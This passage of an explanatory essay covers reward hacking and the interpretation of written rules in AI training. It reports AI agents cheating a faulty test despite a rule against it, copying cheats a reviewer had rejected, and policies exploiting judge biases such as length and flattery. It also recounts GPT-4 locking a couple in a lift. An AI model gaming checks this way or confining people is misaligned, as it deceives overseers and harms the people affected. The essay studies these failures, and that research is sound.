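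The prompt is therefore an input, but its effect depends on associations the model learned from language. Predicting what a reward will teach such a model requires considering how the model represents the prompt, which may differ from how a careful human reader would understand it.

### Copying a cheat after a reviewer has rejected it

Statements about what is acceptable can change a model's behaviour even without training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 AI agents whose weights never changed. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to get round the test. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed the test or report the test as faulty.

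Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone, compared with 94 percent of those who could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result. In another experiment, 30 of 68 solitary agents cheated after reading a single sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Among agents in teams whose instructions omitted that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. Neither group had any teammate's work to look at. The sentence described how the check worked and did not remove the rule against cheating.

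Vaid suggests that the agents treat acceptance as permission. In Raymond Turner's terms, either the written rule or the test could be the standard an agent's work must meet, and acceptance suggests that it is the test. An employee might reason the same way if managers announced a rule and then promoted the people who broke it.

Permission doesn't fully explain the copying, since rejecting a cheat didn't stop others from copying it. Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labeled "rejected". In a different test, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96 to 68 percent. A cheat in the record also gives agents working code for a test that every correct program fails, and they can still copy that code when the cheat is labeled "rejected".

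The agents' responses also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that the test accepted. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, so the exact percentages may not hold for other models.

### When the grader reads a rubric

Developers increasingly use language models to produce the reward as well. This is useful for tasks such as giving medical advice, where no simple test can recognise a good answer. Someone writes a *rubric*, a list of criteria in ordinary language, and a second model called the judge scores each response against it. In the notation of *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward is:

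r(x, y) = J(x, y, R)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, R is the rubric, and J is the judge's score.

Suppose a patient asks whether to take ibuprofen with blood pressure medicine, and a language model judge grades the responses with a rubric that gives 5 points for warning that the drugs can interact. One response says that "medicines can sometimes affect each other", which may or may not count as a warning. The judge's weights determine its output, apart from rounding and any random choice of words, but not whether that output is correct. To check the output, a developer has to read the criterion and decide what it requires.

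"What the reward function means" can still refer to the same three things, but the intended computation has changed from a subtraction, in CoastRunners, to whatever score a competent reader would give by the rubric, and competent readers may disagree.

A rubric reward can fail in two ways. First, the judge may misapply a criterion, so that the actual computation departs from the intended one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions earlier work in which models learned to add long self-evaluations to their answers, which led the judge to give them undeserved credit. Second, the rubric may leave something out, even if the judge applies every criterion correctly. If the ibuprofen rubric doesn't mention dosage, a response that recommends a dangerous dose can earn all 10 points. *RubricArmor* (2026) reports that rubrics written by language models often have such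 gaps, and that poor responses can earn full reward from them. In this second kind of failure, as in CoastRunners, the reward is computed as intended but doesn't serve the designer's purpose.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* models the judge's score as a sum:

J = r_true + B + ε

r_true is the response's real quality, B is the judge's bias toward things such as length and flattery, and ε is random noise. If one answer has a quality of 7 and no bias in its favour, while another has a quality of 5 and gains 3 from bias, the judge prefers the worse answer by 8 to 7. Reward hacking occurs when training increases B. The formula has no separate term for a criterion missing from the rubric, so it describes a flawed judge better than a flawed text.

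*Rubric Dropout* (2026) observed the effect in training on medical and science questions. It graded the same responses with the judge used in training and with a stronger one, and found that the policy was learning to satisfy the first judge without writing better responses. To make any particular weakness harder to exploit, it left out a random part of the rubric at each step, ideally 30 to 50 percent of the criteria. The comparison depends on treating the stronger judge as the standard, and that judge is also a language model reading a rubric.

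Developers could avoid such disagreements by declaring one judge correct by definition, much as programmers treat CPython, but they seem unwilling to. MIRI describes a reward model at OpenAI that gave higher scores to answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it began to mention creatures, and developers used their outputs to fine-tune newer models, which then mentioned them excessively too. The reward model gave each answer a definite score, but the episode counts as a failure only because nobody had meant to reward mentions of creatures.

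### One rule and five judges

Anthropic's Constitutional AI method also gives a language model written principles to apply. In its reinforcement learning stage, a model compares two responses and chooses the one that better follows a principle drawn at random from a list. Those choices then train another model to prefer such responses.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that developers have neglected the problem of interpreting these principles. In their opening example, GPT-4 controls a lift and is given the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. GPT-4 is told that the city is in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple then ask for the lobby, it locks them in the lift to keep them safe. It releases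 them only after it is told that some time has passed, reasoning that keeping them there risks doing more harm than good.

To measure the problem, the researchers turned 56 principles from an earlier constitution for Anthropic's Claude models into rules such as "Your response must support and encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". They asked five language models whether responses in real conversations followed these rules. For 20 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85 percent of conversations.

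They express the amount of disagreement as an entropy:

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

P(y) is the share of judges who give verdict y. With base-2 logarithms, D is 0 when all five judges agree, about 0.72 when they split four to one, and about 0.97 when they split three to two.

Any of the five judges could serve as a reward function with definite outputs, but they would reward different behaviour under the same written rule. A developer who chose one would therefore also be choosing an interpretation, perhaps without knowing it. All five tended to read the rules broadly, though some rules received narrower readings. Examining how the judges compute their answers cannot show which one reads a rule correctly.

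He and colleagues then wrote 12 strategies, based on legal practice, to tell the judges how to interpret the rules. A narrow one resembles textualism, the theory that courts should keep to a law's wording, and a broad one resembles purposivism, which gives weight to the law's purpose. On the five most divisive rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges had no strategy. Only a few of the strategies improved agreement on the rule about humanity's benefit, while many improved it on a rule against making assumptions about the user.

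Five judges can agree on a narrow reading of a rule that its authors never wanted, so their agreement doesn't show that the reading is correct. But the result does show that an instruction about interpretation can change the reward even when the rule, the response and the judge's weights stay the same.

### How the laboratories ask models to read their documents

AI companies now include such instructions in their own documents. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, and Jose and Stastny note that the company uses it in training. Where the text needs interpretation, Anthropic asks Claude to choose the reading that makes the document "the most coherent version of itself". Claude is supposed to judge this by the text, Anthropic's explanations and views on particular cases, and its own understanding of the company's broader intentions.

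OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In it, OpenAI tells models to respect the "letter and spirit" of instructions by considering their intent and context as well as their literal wording. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the Spec as a "living document" that OpenAI changes when it finds new cases.

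Neither company adopts the identity thesis, which holds that a text's meaning is its authors' intention. Anthropic lists its intentions as one consideration among several, and the most coherent reading of a long document might be one none of its authors had in mind. But both companies reject a purely literal reading and expect the reader to consider what the authors wanted.

A judge that applied Anthropic's clause would still output one number for each response, and its weights would determine what "most coherent" meant in practice. A developer checking whether the number was right would also have to interpret the constitution, using the same clause.
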